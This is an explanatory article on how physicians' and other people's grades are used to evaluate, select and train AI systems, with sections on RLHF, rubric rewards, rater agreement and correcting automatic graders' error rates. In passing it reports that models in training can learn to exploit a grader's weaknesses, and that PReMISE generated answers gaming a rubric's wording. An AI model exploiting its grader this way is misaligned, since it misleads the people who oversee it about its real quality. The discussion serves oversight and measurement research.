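# Human judgements as evaluation standard and as training signal in AI oversight

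## What a human grade can be used for

Companies and researchers who build AI systems rely on people to judge what those systems produce. A person, called a grader, reads an answer, a summary or a piece of code and records a grade, which may be a score, a pass or fail, or a preference for one output over another. Developers use grades to measure how good a system is and as data for changing it, and sometimes they use the same grades for both.

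For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025), two researchers put 222 health questions, of the kind people type into a search engine, to four public chatbots in late 2024 and collected 888 answers. Fifteen licensed physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written which. They were told to mark an answer "Acceptable" if it was at least as good as a written reply from a board-certified physician in the relevant specialty. Otherwise they marked it "Problematic" and tagged the reason. One tag, "Unsafe", covered answers that could harm a patient who acted on them.

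One question asked what to do if a child is constipated. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, suggested water or a little diluted fruit juice for a baby. The physician objected that infants under six months should not have water, which can disturb the salts in their blood badly enough to kill them. Under the study's definitions, an answer with that fault is both "Problematic" and "Unsafe". Different people can then use that grade for different purposes.

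### Measuring, calibrating and choosing

In the study by Draelos and colleagues, physicians found 96 of Llama's 222 answers problematic (43.2%), compared with 70 for GPT-4o (31.5%), 61 for Gemini (27.5%) and 48 for Claude (21.6%). The study used these grades to measure the chatbots, not to change them. Measurement is the first use of a grade, and it needs an evaluation standard, meaning the criteria and reference grades against which someone measures a model. Here the written definitions were the criteria and the physicians supplied the grades. Only one physician graded each question, so a reader cannot separate a bad answer from a strict grader. The models are also long out of date. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that by June 2026 a panel of physicians rated the answers of its GPT-5.5 Instant model above answers that other physicians had written with unlimited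 time and internet access. That is a company's account of its own product, but the basic procedure is the same, with physicians reading and judging answers.

Grading 888 answers takes a lot of physician time, and developers want to grade far more than that, so they use a language model as an automatic grader. The physicians' grades then have a second use in calibration, which means measuring the automatic grader's errors so that people can correct and interpret its scores. To do this, a developer has it grade the same 888 answers and compares its grades with the physicians'.

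Simple agreement is a poor measure of those errors. The physicians marked 275 of the 888 answers problematic, so an automatic grader that passed every answer would still agree with them 69% of the time. Its false pass rate, the share of bad outputs that it accepts as good, would be 100%. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) compared an automatic grader's verdicts with those of four physicians, who checked a model's answers on hospital cases against lists of criteria. The grader and the physicians matched on 76.7% of verdicts, but kappa was only 0.42. The paper calls that "substantial" agreement, although 0.42 is near the bottom of the "moderate" band on the scale it cites.

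An automatic grader can also be sound on some criteria but not others. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, cites a comparison by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five automatic graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. *AI Consilium* concludes that physicians should remain the main reference and that developers should validate an automatic grader against them on each criterion.

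A third use is choosing between finished models. Suppose a developer has two versions of a chatbot and can release only one. Physicians grade both, and the developer releases the version with fewer problematic answers. The developer has used the grades as a selection signal, to pick which version the public gets without changing the weights of either (the numbers inside a model that determine what it writes).

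Choosing well between models takes many grades. With 222 answers per chatbot, Draelos and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between Claude and Llama, but not between Claude and GPT-4o, even though those two were almost ten percentage points apart. The choice also depends on who does the grading. Nagar and colleagues showed physicians pairs of answers, one from GPT-5 and one from a much smaller model that the team had trained for hospital work, with the names hidden. Two orthopaedic surgeons, working on spine cases, preferred the small model in 85.6% of comparisons. Two family doctors, working on cases involving obesity, preferred it in 48.0%. Some of that difference may come from the cases, but the written comments suggest that the graders mattered too. The surgeons liked exhaustive lists because they saw missing something as negligence, while the family doctors wanted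 the answer first and fewer costly tests. The surgeons' grades would lead a hospital to choose the small model, while the family doctors' grades would give it little reason to prefer either one.

### Updating the weights

In the fourth use, the grade changes the model itself. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) traces it to work in 2017 by Christiano and colleagues, who used people's choices between pairs of behaviours to train programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Ouyang and colleagues brought the method to large language models in 2022 with InstructGPT.

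The InstructGPT recipe begins with imitation. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train the model to produce text like them. Next come the grades. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and people say which of two they prefer. The physicians' verdicts on the constipation question would convert easily into this form, because one physician graded all four chatbots' answers to each question. If three were acceptable and one was not, the grades would yield three pairs, each with a winner and a loser. (Draelos and colleagues trained nothing on their grades; the conversion is only an illustration.)

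Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) states the usual rule connecting the numbers to the choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a person who sees prompt *x* prefers answer *y₁* to answer *y₂*. On the right, *r* is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a 2-point lead for *y₁* gives about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so an answer's score is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities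 fit the choices people made. If this goes well, the reward model learns from the physician's objection to water and tends to score such advice low for any small baby, even in answers that no physician has read.

The last step is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. The language model writes a fresh answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Repeated over many prompts, this raises the predicted grade. Developers do not let the score rise at any price, however. In the standard form they maximise

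$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where the first term is the average score and the second is a penalty. The penalty grows as the model being trained, π, moves away from a fixed earlier copy of itself, π_ref, and β sets how heavily the drift counts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the comparisons, the reward model and the restrained optimisation as parts of one system, and calls the result both powerful and fragile. The fragility is easy to see from the construction: the language model is climbing towards a prediction of what people would prefer, and the prediction can be wrong.

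Some methods leave out the reward model. In Direct Preference Optimization, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes as a one-stage alternative, developers train the language model directly on the recorded comparisons, so the physician's grade still affects the model's weights.

An automatic grader can also replace the reward model. Instead of training a model to predict scores from thousands of comparisons, developers give a language model a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria, and have it check each answer against every criterion. The physician's objection might become a criterion that deducts points from any answer recommending water for an infant under six months. *MedUPS* (2026), a project on diagnosing uncommon diseases, uses a small rubric. An automatic grader gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of four criteria. Correctness counts three times, support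 from the visible case details counts twice, and specificity and completeness count once each, so the maximum is 14. An answer that is fully correct and fully supported, but vague and only half complete, gets 6 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 11, and its reward is 11/14, or about 0.79. The team fixed the weights in advance and did not test others, so their effect on the trained model is unknown.

MedUPS feeds the reward into an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is common in this kind of training. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the algorithm calculates how many standard deviations each reward is above or below the group's average. If four answers receive rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, so the first answer scores about +1.4, the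 middle two score zero and the last scores about −1.4. The update makes the model more likely to write answers like the first and less likely to write answers like the last.

Human judgement enters such a system mainly through the rubric, where physicians' time is also expensive. In *ClinAlign* (2026), a language model drafts the rubrics and physicians correct them. *ConRub-Med* (2026) goes further by having three language models propose criteria independently and a fourth keep only those that all three support. A rubric can be used to score a test as well as to supply a reward, and Nagar and colleagues use theirs for both.

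### What happens after the grade

In all of these uses, the physician may have read the same answer about a constipated baby and written the same grade, "Problematic". The record alone doesn't show what the grade was for, so the definitions depend on how it is used afterwards. If people measure a model or an automatic grader against the grade, it is part of an evaluation standard. If they use it to choose among finished models or training recipes, it is a selection signal. If they use the grade, or any score derived from it, to update a model's weights, it is a training signal. Derived scores count because most of the updating in RLHF relies on the reward model's predictions, and people read only a small part of the material.

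One grade can fall under several of these definitions. Nagar and colleagues used a single set of physician annotations to adapt the prompts of their automatic graders, to check how well various graders agreed with physicians, and to compare finished models. OpenAI works on a much larger scale. When OpenAI (2026) announced its healthcare products in January, it said that its network of more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 600,000 model outputs and that their feedback had "directly informed model training". In June it put the count at more than 700,000 and said the physicians helped it "define, measure, and improve" health answers. OpenAI does not say in either announcement whether it keeps the grades that inform training separate from those it uses for measurement.

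Researchers have tended to study the two roles separately. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) analyses citations and finds that research on evaluation metrics and research on reward models develop mostly in isolation from each other. It argues that people in both fields face the same design choices and run into the same defects.

The overlap matters most for oversight, which here means that people find out what an AI system does and can act on it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), an analysis of human roles in running AI systems, defines an overseer as someone prepared and positioned to monitor a system and to intervene when necessary, to substantially reduce its risks. Someone who approves the system's outputs without checking them does not qualify. The paper connects this definition with Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which calls for effective oversight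 of high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists the forms of intervention: correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision, and retraining or redesigning the system.

Retraining differs from the other items on that list because it produces a new system. What people have learned about a system still holds after they halt it, but after retraining it on their grades, they have to find out what the new one does. They may well use the same grades to do this, or graders built from them. The decisions of a reviewer who can stop a system's actions may even become the next round of training data.

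Developers already have a practical reason to keep an independent check. OpenAI's *Graders* documents a tool, which the company is now retiring, that let customers use automatic graders both to test a model and to train it. *Graders* warns that a model in training sometimes learns to exploit a grader's weaknesses, and advises comparing the grader's scores with evaluations by human experts. A model that has exploited the grader will get high scores from the grader and low ones from the experts. This comparison is useful only if the experts' judgements are still a sound test, but by then the developer may have trained on those too. This raises the question of when the same judgement can be used for both training and testing.

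## How human grades define a standard

A physician who marks an answer "Problematic" is giving an opinion, and a colleague might have passed the same answer. Before a developer can test a model against such grades, people have to choose the graders and the criteria, measure how much the graders agree, and resolve the cases where they disagree. They then keep the resulting standard unchanged so that developers can test the next model the same way.

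### From opinions to criteria

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps for a Chinese medical benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. The team's 141 physicians built 2,500 cases and gave each one 30 criteria that an answer either meets or fails. The team settled on 30 after a pilot batch in which shorter lists missed a case's core content and longer ones included minor details. A second physician reviewed every case, and senior clinicians audited about a fifth of those that passed a first screening.

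To decide how many criteria a good answer should meet, the team then asked physicians to write their own answers to 285 cases and had a separate group of physicians grade them. These answers met 10.19 of the 30 criteria on average, so the team set the threshold at ten. An answer that meets fewer than ten earns nothing on the benchmark's main score.

Physicians met only a third of the criteria, which is odd if the criteria describe what a good physician would say. The physicians may have written hurried answers, or the criteria may reward thoroughness that few patients need. The grades alone can't show why, and Zheng and colleagues warn against treating ten as a safety threshold. They also dropped cases on which the answers of three existing models scored above 50%, so low scores on the benchmark partly reflect their choice of cases.

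Teams settle disputes over criteria in different ways. For *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultations, three experts voted independently on each draft criterion, and two votes were enough to keep it. *MedRealMM* (2026), which covers Chinese online consultations, sent each rubric back to physicians in rounds until they asked for no more changes. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of an OpenAI benchmark of the same name, reports that three or more physicians adjudicated every example over three phases. A vote records how many people objected. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings that a vote would only count, but if everyone ends up agreeing, the final rubric doesn't show that anyone had objected.

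### Measuring agreement

Reliability is the degree to which graders give the same output the same grade. Researchers measure it by having at least two people grade the same outputs separately, since agreement between people who have discussed their grades is weak evidence of reliability. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) also recommends practice rounds, short sessions and a small pilot, so that the effects of fatigue and unclear instructions aren't mistaken for differences of opinion.

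The usual measure for two graders is kappa, or Cohen's kappa in full, which corrects for chance agreement as follows:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed share of outputs on which the graders agree, and *p_e* is the share expected by chance. Suppose two graders agree on 85 of every 100 outputs, and each passes 80 of every 100. If they passed outputs at random at that rate, both would pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the outputs and both would fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so *p_e* is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.17 / 0.32, or about 0.53, which is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

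The graders' 85% agreement overstates how well they agree on failures. Each grader fails 40 of the 200 outputs, but they fail only 25 of the same ones. If a developer is using the grades to catch bad answers, that overlap matters more than the 145 answers that both graders passed.

Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the grades are the same, because it can be low even if the graders usually agree. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of OpenAI's HealthBench, two physicians reviewed criteria that an earlier physician had already selected and edited. They agreed on 93.7% of them, yet kappa was close to zero. Both had approved 93.6%, so they almost never agreed on a rejection, and two people who each approved 97% at random would have agreed about as often. *JHealthBench-L* treats the high agreement as a sign that the earlier physician had done good work, and makes no claim from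 it about reliability.

A similar effect makes kappas hard to compare. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) audited the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results. They checked a program's ratings of 29 web pages against those of human coders. On one criterion, the two agreed 76% of the time and kappa was 0.50. On another, they agreed 86% of the time, but kappa was only 0.26 because most pages passed. A reader therefore needs the pass rate to interpret the kappa.

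HealthBench and several benchmarks modelled on it report a different measure, macro-F1, which is the average of a score for passes and a score for fails. The score for passes is twice the number of outputs that both graders passed, divided by the total number of passes they gave. In the example above, that is 290/320, or 0.91. The same calculation for fails gives 50/80, or 0.63, so macro-F1 is 0.77. Two graders who passed outputs at random, but at the same rate, would get about 0.50, so a macro-F1 of 0.70 is less impressive than it looks. When two graders have the same pass rate, macro-F1 equals (1 + κ)/2.

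Zheng and colleagues compared two groups of physicians, one mostly residents and the other mostly more senior attending physicians, on 82,500 matched decisions. Agreement, measured by macro-F1, averaged 0.772 but ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model had written the answers. The groups disagreed most often about answers that sounded plausible but left something implicit, such as when the patient should go to an emergency department. Different physicians graded different models, which may explain part of the range. Still, reliability seems to depend on the outputs as well as on the graders and the criteria, so a rubric that gave consistent grades for last year's models may not do so for the next one.

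### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Validity is how well grades measure what they are meant to measure. Two graders who pass every confident answer and fail every hesitant one have a kappa of 1, but their grades don't measure whether the answers are true.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a milder version of this among real graders. They asked paid online crowdworkers to mark various kinds of error in outputs. Agreement was good, ranging from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals to answer on Gwet's AC1, a measure that is more reliable than kappa when one grade is much more common than the others.

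In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously. They checked 300 examples of each error type themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the text was assertive. In cautious text, the crowdworkers reported more factual errors than in ordinary outputs, while the researchers found fewer. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers' grades would have concluded that caution made the models less accurate.

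The evidence is limited because the researchers served as the experts and knew what they were looking for, the graders agreed least on factual errors, and the models date from 2023. Specialists may be harder to sway than crowdworkers, but they too can see tone at a glance and have to work to find a factual error. Adding graders wouldn't solve the problem, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ from person to person. If everyone trusts a confident tone a little too much, the average grade for confident answers will still be too high.

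Efforts to raise agreement between graders can lower validity. Kraus and Kroll retell the case of researchers at UCLA who sorted television programmes by how violent they were and worked hard to make their graders consistent. The graders came to agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The rules were precise enough for everyone to follow, but they no longer matched what viewers mean by violence.

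Newer work finds the same gap when language models do the grading. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, had one model write answers designed to score well on a criterion while violating its intent, and another model check that they did violate it. Rewording the criteria cut the share of these attempts that succeeded from 46.4% to 36.0%. Agreement among three automatic graders hardly changed, with Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa that can handle more than two graders) moving from 0.531 to 0.519. Agreement alone would not have revealed that the original rubric was easier to exploit. To test validity, a team needs evidence from outside the grades, such as a check by people with more knowledge or time.

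### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025, and later medical benchmarks borrow heavily from it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the company worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and assembled 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or clinician, along with 48,562 criteria for grading the model's replies. *Health-SCORE* (2026), which looks for cheaper ways to produce such criteria, notes that the physicians' work took 11 months.

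*Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, describes the construction. Language models generated most of the conversations. OpenAI filtered them for relevance, realism and consistency, then physicians from 26 specialties wrote criteria for each conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Medmarks* quotes one that gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another that deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. A reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the maximum possible.

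Another 34 criteria, called consensus criteria, recur across conversations and together cover 3,671 of them. OpenAI defined these criteria in advance for critical behaviours, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care, and *Medmarks* reports that multiple physicians validated them.

OpenAI also had physicians grade replies against the consensus criteria, and it published the grades. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed all 60,896 grades, which came from 186 of the physicians. The grades cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one reply and one criterion. Nearly every case had exactly two graders, and the graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all grades were "met", chance alone would produce agreement on about 65% of cases. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.36, which is low for criteria that physicians had validated beforehand.

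The automatic grader agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another. OpenAI reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 between GPT-4.1, the model it used for grading, and the physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas relay the company's breakdown, in which agreement ranged from 55% to 75% both between two physicians and between the model and a physician. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on a random sample of 3,000 cases and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.681 between physicians.

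That small lead is weak evidence that the grader has better judgement than the physicians. A grader that gives the typical physician's verdict every time will match any one physician more often than a second physician does, because the second physician sometimes departs from the typical verdict. Borgohain and Mariathas read a similar result from another benchmark as a sign of greater consistency rather than better judgement.

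These agreement figures also cover only the 34 consensus criteria. Physicians wrote most of HealthBench's criteria each for a single conversation, and the published grades don't show whether a second physician would apply these criteria in the same way. They may be more reliable, since a specific claim about a drug is easier to check than a general one about good communication, but this is a guess.

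### Noise or information

When two physicians disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or both may be right by their own standards. Kraus and Kroll call the first kind of disagreement noise, which obscures an existing correct answer, and the second kind signal, which shows that reasonable people differ. They expect mostly noise when graders count how often a name appears in a document. When graders decide whether a remark is sexist, they draw on their own experience and beliefs, and there is no single correct answer.

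Teams that treat disagreement as noise usually take a majority vote. For *ClinAlign*, three physicians chose between two answers to each question. They were unanimous in 55.2% of cases and split two to one in the rest, and the majority's choice always became the reference grade. This standard is simple to use, but it counts a model's answer as equally wrong whether one physician chose it or none did. Some teams discard disputed items instead, which raises the agreement figures but leaves borderline cases out of the standard.

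A team that treats disagreement as information keeps the whole spread of grades and measures how closely a model matches it. The standard can then record that a third of physicians objected to an answer, though someone still has to decide whether that many objections justify withholding the answer. The choice of graders also matters more, because the spread describes only the people who were asked. In the study by Nagar and colleagues, an average of the surgeons' and the family doctors' preferences would not have described either group.

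Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians grading HealthBench disagreed more often when a question left out information or was badly phrased. They split in 28.0% of those cases, compared with 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. Real uncertainty in medicine didn't drive the disagreement, since graders split in only 13.4% of cases where physicians had judged in a separate exercise that a question was medically ambiguous but otherwise clear. Correcting for strict and lenient graders would also remove little of the noise, because differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders changed the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points.

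Rewriting the question resolves that last kind of disagreement. The question about a constipated child didn't mention the child's age. A physician who pictures a four-month-old will fail an answer that suggests water, and one who pictures a toddler may pass it. Neither has made a mistake, and they probably share the same values. Adding the age to the question removes their disagreement.

However, missing information accounts for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained. Some of it may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently, which can't be measured here because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians are similarly inconsistent when they grade chatbots, a good part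 of the disagreement in HealthBench is noise.

### Criteria that change during grading

All of this assumes that graders know what they are looking for before they start. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who build products with language models try to write criteria and grade outputs by them. The participants mainly checked a model's lists of the people, companies and other named things in 100 tweets. They used a tool that suggested criteria, collected their thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades, and searched for automatic checks that matched those grades.

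The participants' criteria kept changing, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Participants added criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't thought of, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output whose list included an item that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades, but one twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, to stay consistent with previous grades.

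People need criteria to grade outputs, but they have to grade some outputs to work out what their criteria are. Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot completely determine their criteria before judging outputs. That is a strong claim to base on nine volunteers in sessions of about an hour. Most worked on a task the researchers supplied, so they had little reason to arrive with settled views. Experts can know some criteria in advance. A paediatrician, for example, knows before reading a chatbot's answer that it shouldn't recommend giving water to a three-month-old.

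Experts do revise, though apparently less. The physicians who corrected the rubrics in *ClinAlign* needed 1.34 rounds on average to approve each one, and never more than three. Their job was easier than writing criteria from scratch because they started from drafts and could see the answers.

So a team probably can't fix a good standard before anyone has seen an output, but it can fix one before the final test. Graders can revise the criteria freely on a trial batch, and then the team freezes the wording and has other people apply it to fresh outputs. *JHealthBench-L* skipped the step of having other people apply the rubric, to spare its physicians' time, and acknowledges the drawback. The physicians who graded the answers were revising the rubric in the same session, so their reference grades may reflect what they meant by a criterion as well as its final wording, and someone who has only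 the wording might grade differently.

Frozen criteria also go out of date. The physicians for *MedRealMM* stopped revising when they had no more objections, but a later model may fail in ways none of them had thought of. A team can then revise the criteria, but it also has to regrade the old outputs, or the new scores won't be comparable with the old ones.

The same difficulty arises when people apply a fixed standard to a new kind of output. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench's criteria to grade Google's AI Overviews, which earned 38.2% of the available points. GPT-4.1 did the grading, but the physicians' grades that support its use as a grader were for chatbot replies, not search summaries. Physicians also wrote HealthBench's criteria for conversations, where a good reply to a vague question may be to ask for more detail. An Overview has to answer without a follow-up exchange, so it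 may have lost some points because of its format rather than the quality of its medical information.

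## How automatic graders are calibrated against people

As a grader, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, but to interpret its scores, a developer also needs to know how often it errs in each direction. Calibration measures those error rates. People grade a sample of outputs without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the developer tabulates the grader's errors. The developer can then use a short calculation to correct the grader's scores on outputs that nobody has read.

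### The error table

The human-graded sample has to resemble the outputs the developer wants to know about, so the safest method is to draw it at random from those outputs. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends at least 30 human grades for each system being compared, and its accompanying software reports no corrected results below 15.

A team can deliberately include more hard cases in the sample that people grade, provided it adjusts for this afterwards. For *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, two automatic graders judged the same 3,000 answers and disagreed on 252. One researcher graded those 252, and 252 on which the graders had agreed, without seeing the automatic verdicts. The team then weighted the two groups by their share of the 3,000 answers.

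Suppose people have graded 200 answers and found 100 good and 100 bad. The automatic grader's verdicts on the same answers might look like this:

| Automatic verdict | Answers people graded good | Answers people graded bad |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 90 | 10 |
| Fail | 10 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The grader passes 90% of good answers (its sensitivity) and 10% of bad ones (its false pass rate). A single agreement figure would not distinguish between rejecting good answers and passing bad ones. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, the two graders agreed with the researcher almost equally often, at 91.4% for a DeepSeek model and 90.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. But DeepSeek tended to be stricter than the researcher, and Claude more lenient. The team reported DeepSeek's scores, partly because its mistakes would make the results look worse rather than better.

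### Correcting the pass rate

The developer now runs the automatic grader on 1,000 new answers, and it passes 58% of them. Some of those passes are mistakes, and so are some of the failures. If θ is the true share of good answers, the grader should pass 90% of that share and 10% of the rest:

$$0.58 = 0.90\,\theta + 0.10\,(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for θ gives the corrected share:

$$\theta = \frac{0.58 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.60$$

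If 600 of the 1,000 answers are good, the grader passes 540 of them and 40 of the 400 bad ones, for a total of 580.

In general, if *p* is the share of new answers that the grader passes, *s* is its sensitivity and *f* is its false pass rate, then

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other language models.

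In the example, the grader wrongly fails 60 good answers and wrongly passes 40 bad ones, so the errors nearly cancel and the correction is only two points. They would not cancel for a much weaker or stronger model. If only 10% of the answers were good, the same grader would pass 18%, and if 90% were good, it would pass 82%. Raw scores therefore overstate the quality of weak models, understate that of strong ones and make the gap between them look smaller than it is. The share at which this switches depends on the grader. Lee and colleagues give the example of one that passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, which overstates any true share of good answers below 75% and understates any above it.

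The formula corrects the total but not the grades of individual answers. In the example, about 40 of the 580 passed answers are bad, and nobody knows which ones. The corrected total is enough for a developer who wants to know how good a model is, but not for one who plans to send every passed answer to a patient.

The corrected figure is also less certain than you would expect from 1,000 answers, because the 90% and the 10% are estimates from only 100 answers each. The method Lee and colleagues recommend gives a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 67%, a margin of roughly 6.5 points either way. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 200 human grades, so running the automatic grader on a million answers instead of 1,000 would only reduce the margin to about five points.

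If the developer had instead had people grade 200 of the new answers, chosen at random, without the automatic grader, the margin would have been about 6.8 points. So a grader that is right 90% of the time adds almost no precision here. Lee and colleagues found something similar with real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. For all seven automatic graders they tested, the corrected estimate would have been no more precise than one based on the same number of human grades alone. The best graders came close, and on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise.

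The correction becomes unstable when the grader can barely tell good answers from bad. If it passes 55% of good answers and 45% of bad ones, the denominator is 0.10, and an error of one point in the pass rate moves the estimate by ten points. The formula can also return a negative share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compared human and automated reviews of scientific papers, used a language model to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. Of 94 pairs that people had labelled dissimilar, the model called 3 similar, or 3.2%. Whenever it called a smaller share of pairs similar in the full data, the corrected figure would have been negative, so the paper recorded zero.

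### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the human grades more efficiently. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and a great many machine predictions. In grading, the human grades are the measurements and the automatic grades are the predictions. The estimate of the average human grade is

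$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(X_j) - Y_j\big)$$

The first term is the average automatic grade on *N* outputs that no person has read. The second is the average difference between the automatic grade, *f(X)*, and the human grade, *Y*, on *n* outputs that have both. Subtracting the second term from the first removes the automatic grader's average error.

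In the example, suppose people grade 200 answers drawn at random from the same source as the 1,000, and find 120 good and 80 bad. The automatic grader passes 108 of the good answers and 8 of the bad ones, which is 116 in all, or 58%. People passed 60%, so the automatic grader's pass rate is two points too low. It also passed 58% of the 1,000 unread answers, and adding the two points gives 60%, as before. The margin of error is now about 5.3 points, compared with 6.8 using the 200 human grades alone.

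The method works because the automatic grader's errors vary less than the grades do. The grader and the people agree on nine answers in ten, so the difference between their grades is usually zero, and 200 answers are enough to estimate the average difference fairly well. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the method's estimate stays valid even if the predictions are poor, though they then don't help. A later version, PPI++, makes better use of the automatic grades by giving them a weight that shrinks towards zero when they predict human grades badly.

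How much an automatic grader helps depends on ρ², the square of the correlation between its grades and people's. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human grades that would be equally informative on their own:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - n/N\right)}$$

*N* is the number of outputs that the automatic grader has scored, including the *n* that people also graded. In the example, ρ² is about 0.63, so with the best weighting the 200 human grades are worth roughly 400. Arawjo suggests, based on simulations, aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes the human grades worth about one and a half times as many. Below about 0.2, the automatic grades aren't worth using.

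Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human grades a study needs when it also uses automatic grades. Suppose a study would need 200 human grades to be precise enough without automatic grades. If ρ² is 0.70, 65 human grades combined with automatic grades on 2,000 outputs give the same precision. With automatic grades on only 400 outputs, the study needs a little over 90 human grades. The number of human grades can't fall below 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60, however many outputs are graded automatically. If ρ² is only 0.1, a study that would have needed 100 human grades still needs 92 with automatic grades on 400 outputs.

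Human grades are most useful where the automatic grader predicts them poorly. Kim cites a study by Kumar and colleagues in which agreement between experts and language models, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication. In one of Kim's examples, ρ² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 outputs and 0.3 for the other half. The design that needs the fewest human grades has people grade 33 outputs from the first half and 61 from the second. But in the cases Kim tried, this approach saved at most about 13% of human grades compared with a uniform sample. A developer also has to estimate ρ² before the study starts, usually from a small pilot. If the pilot overestimates ρ², the study will collect too few human grades.

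### How much agreement to expect

Researchers compare an automatic grader's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, because no grader can agree with everyone when the people who supply the reference grades differ among themselves. Physicians grading HealthBench, for example, disagreed with one another on slightly more than a fifth of answers, so an automatic grader that disagreed with a physician on a fifth of answers would agree with physicians about as often as they agree with each other. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, had three people independently grade each of 45 solutions to check whether the automatic grader differed from them more than they differed from one another. The people who wrote the problems also graded the solutions, but the team left their grades out of the comparison because they already had an intended solution in mind.

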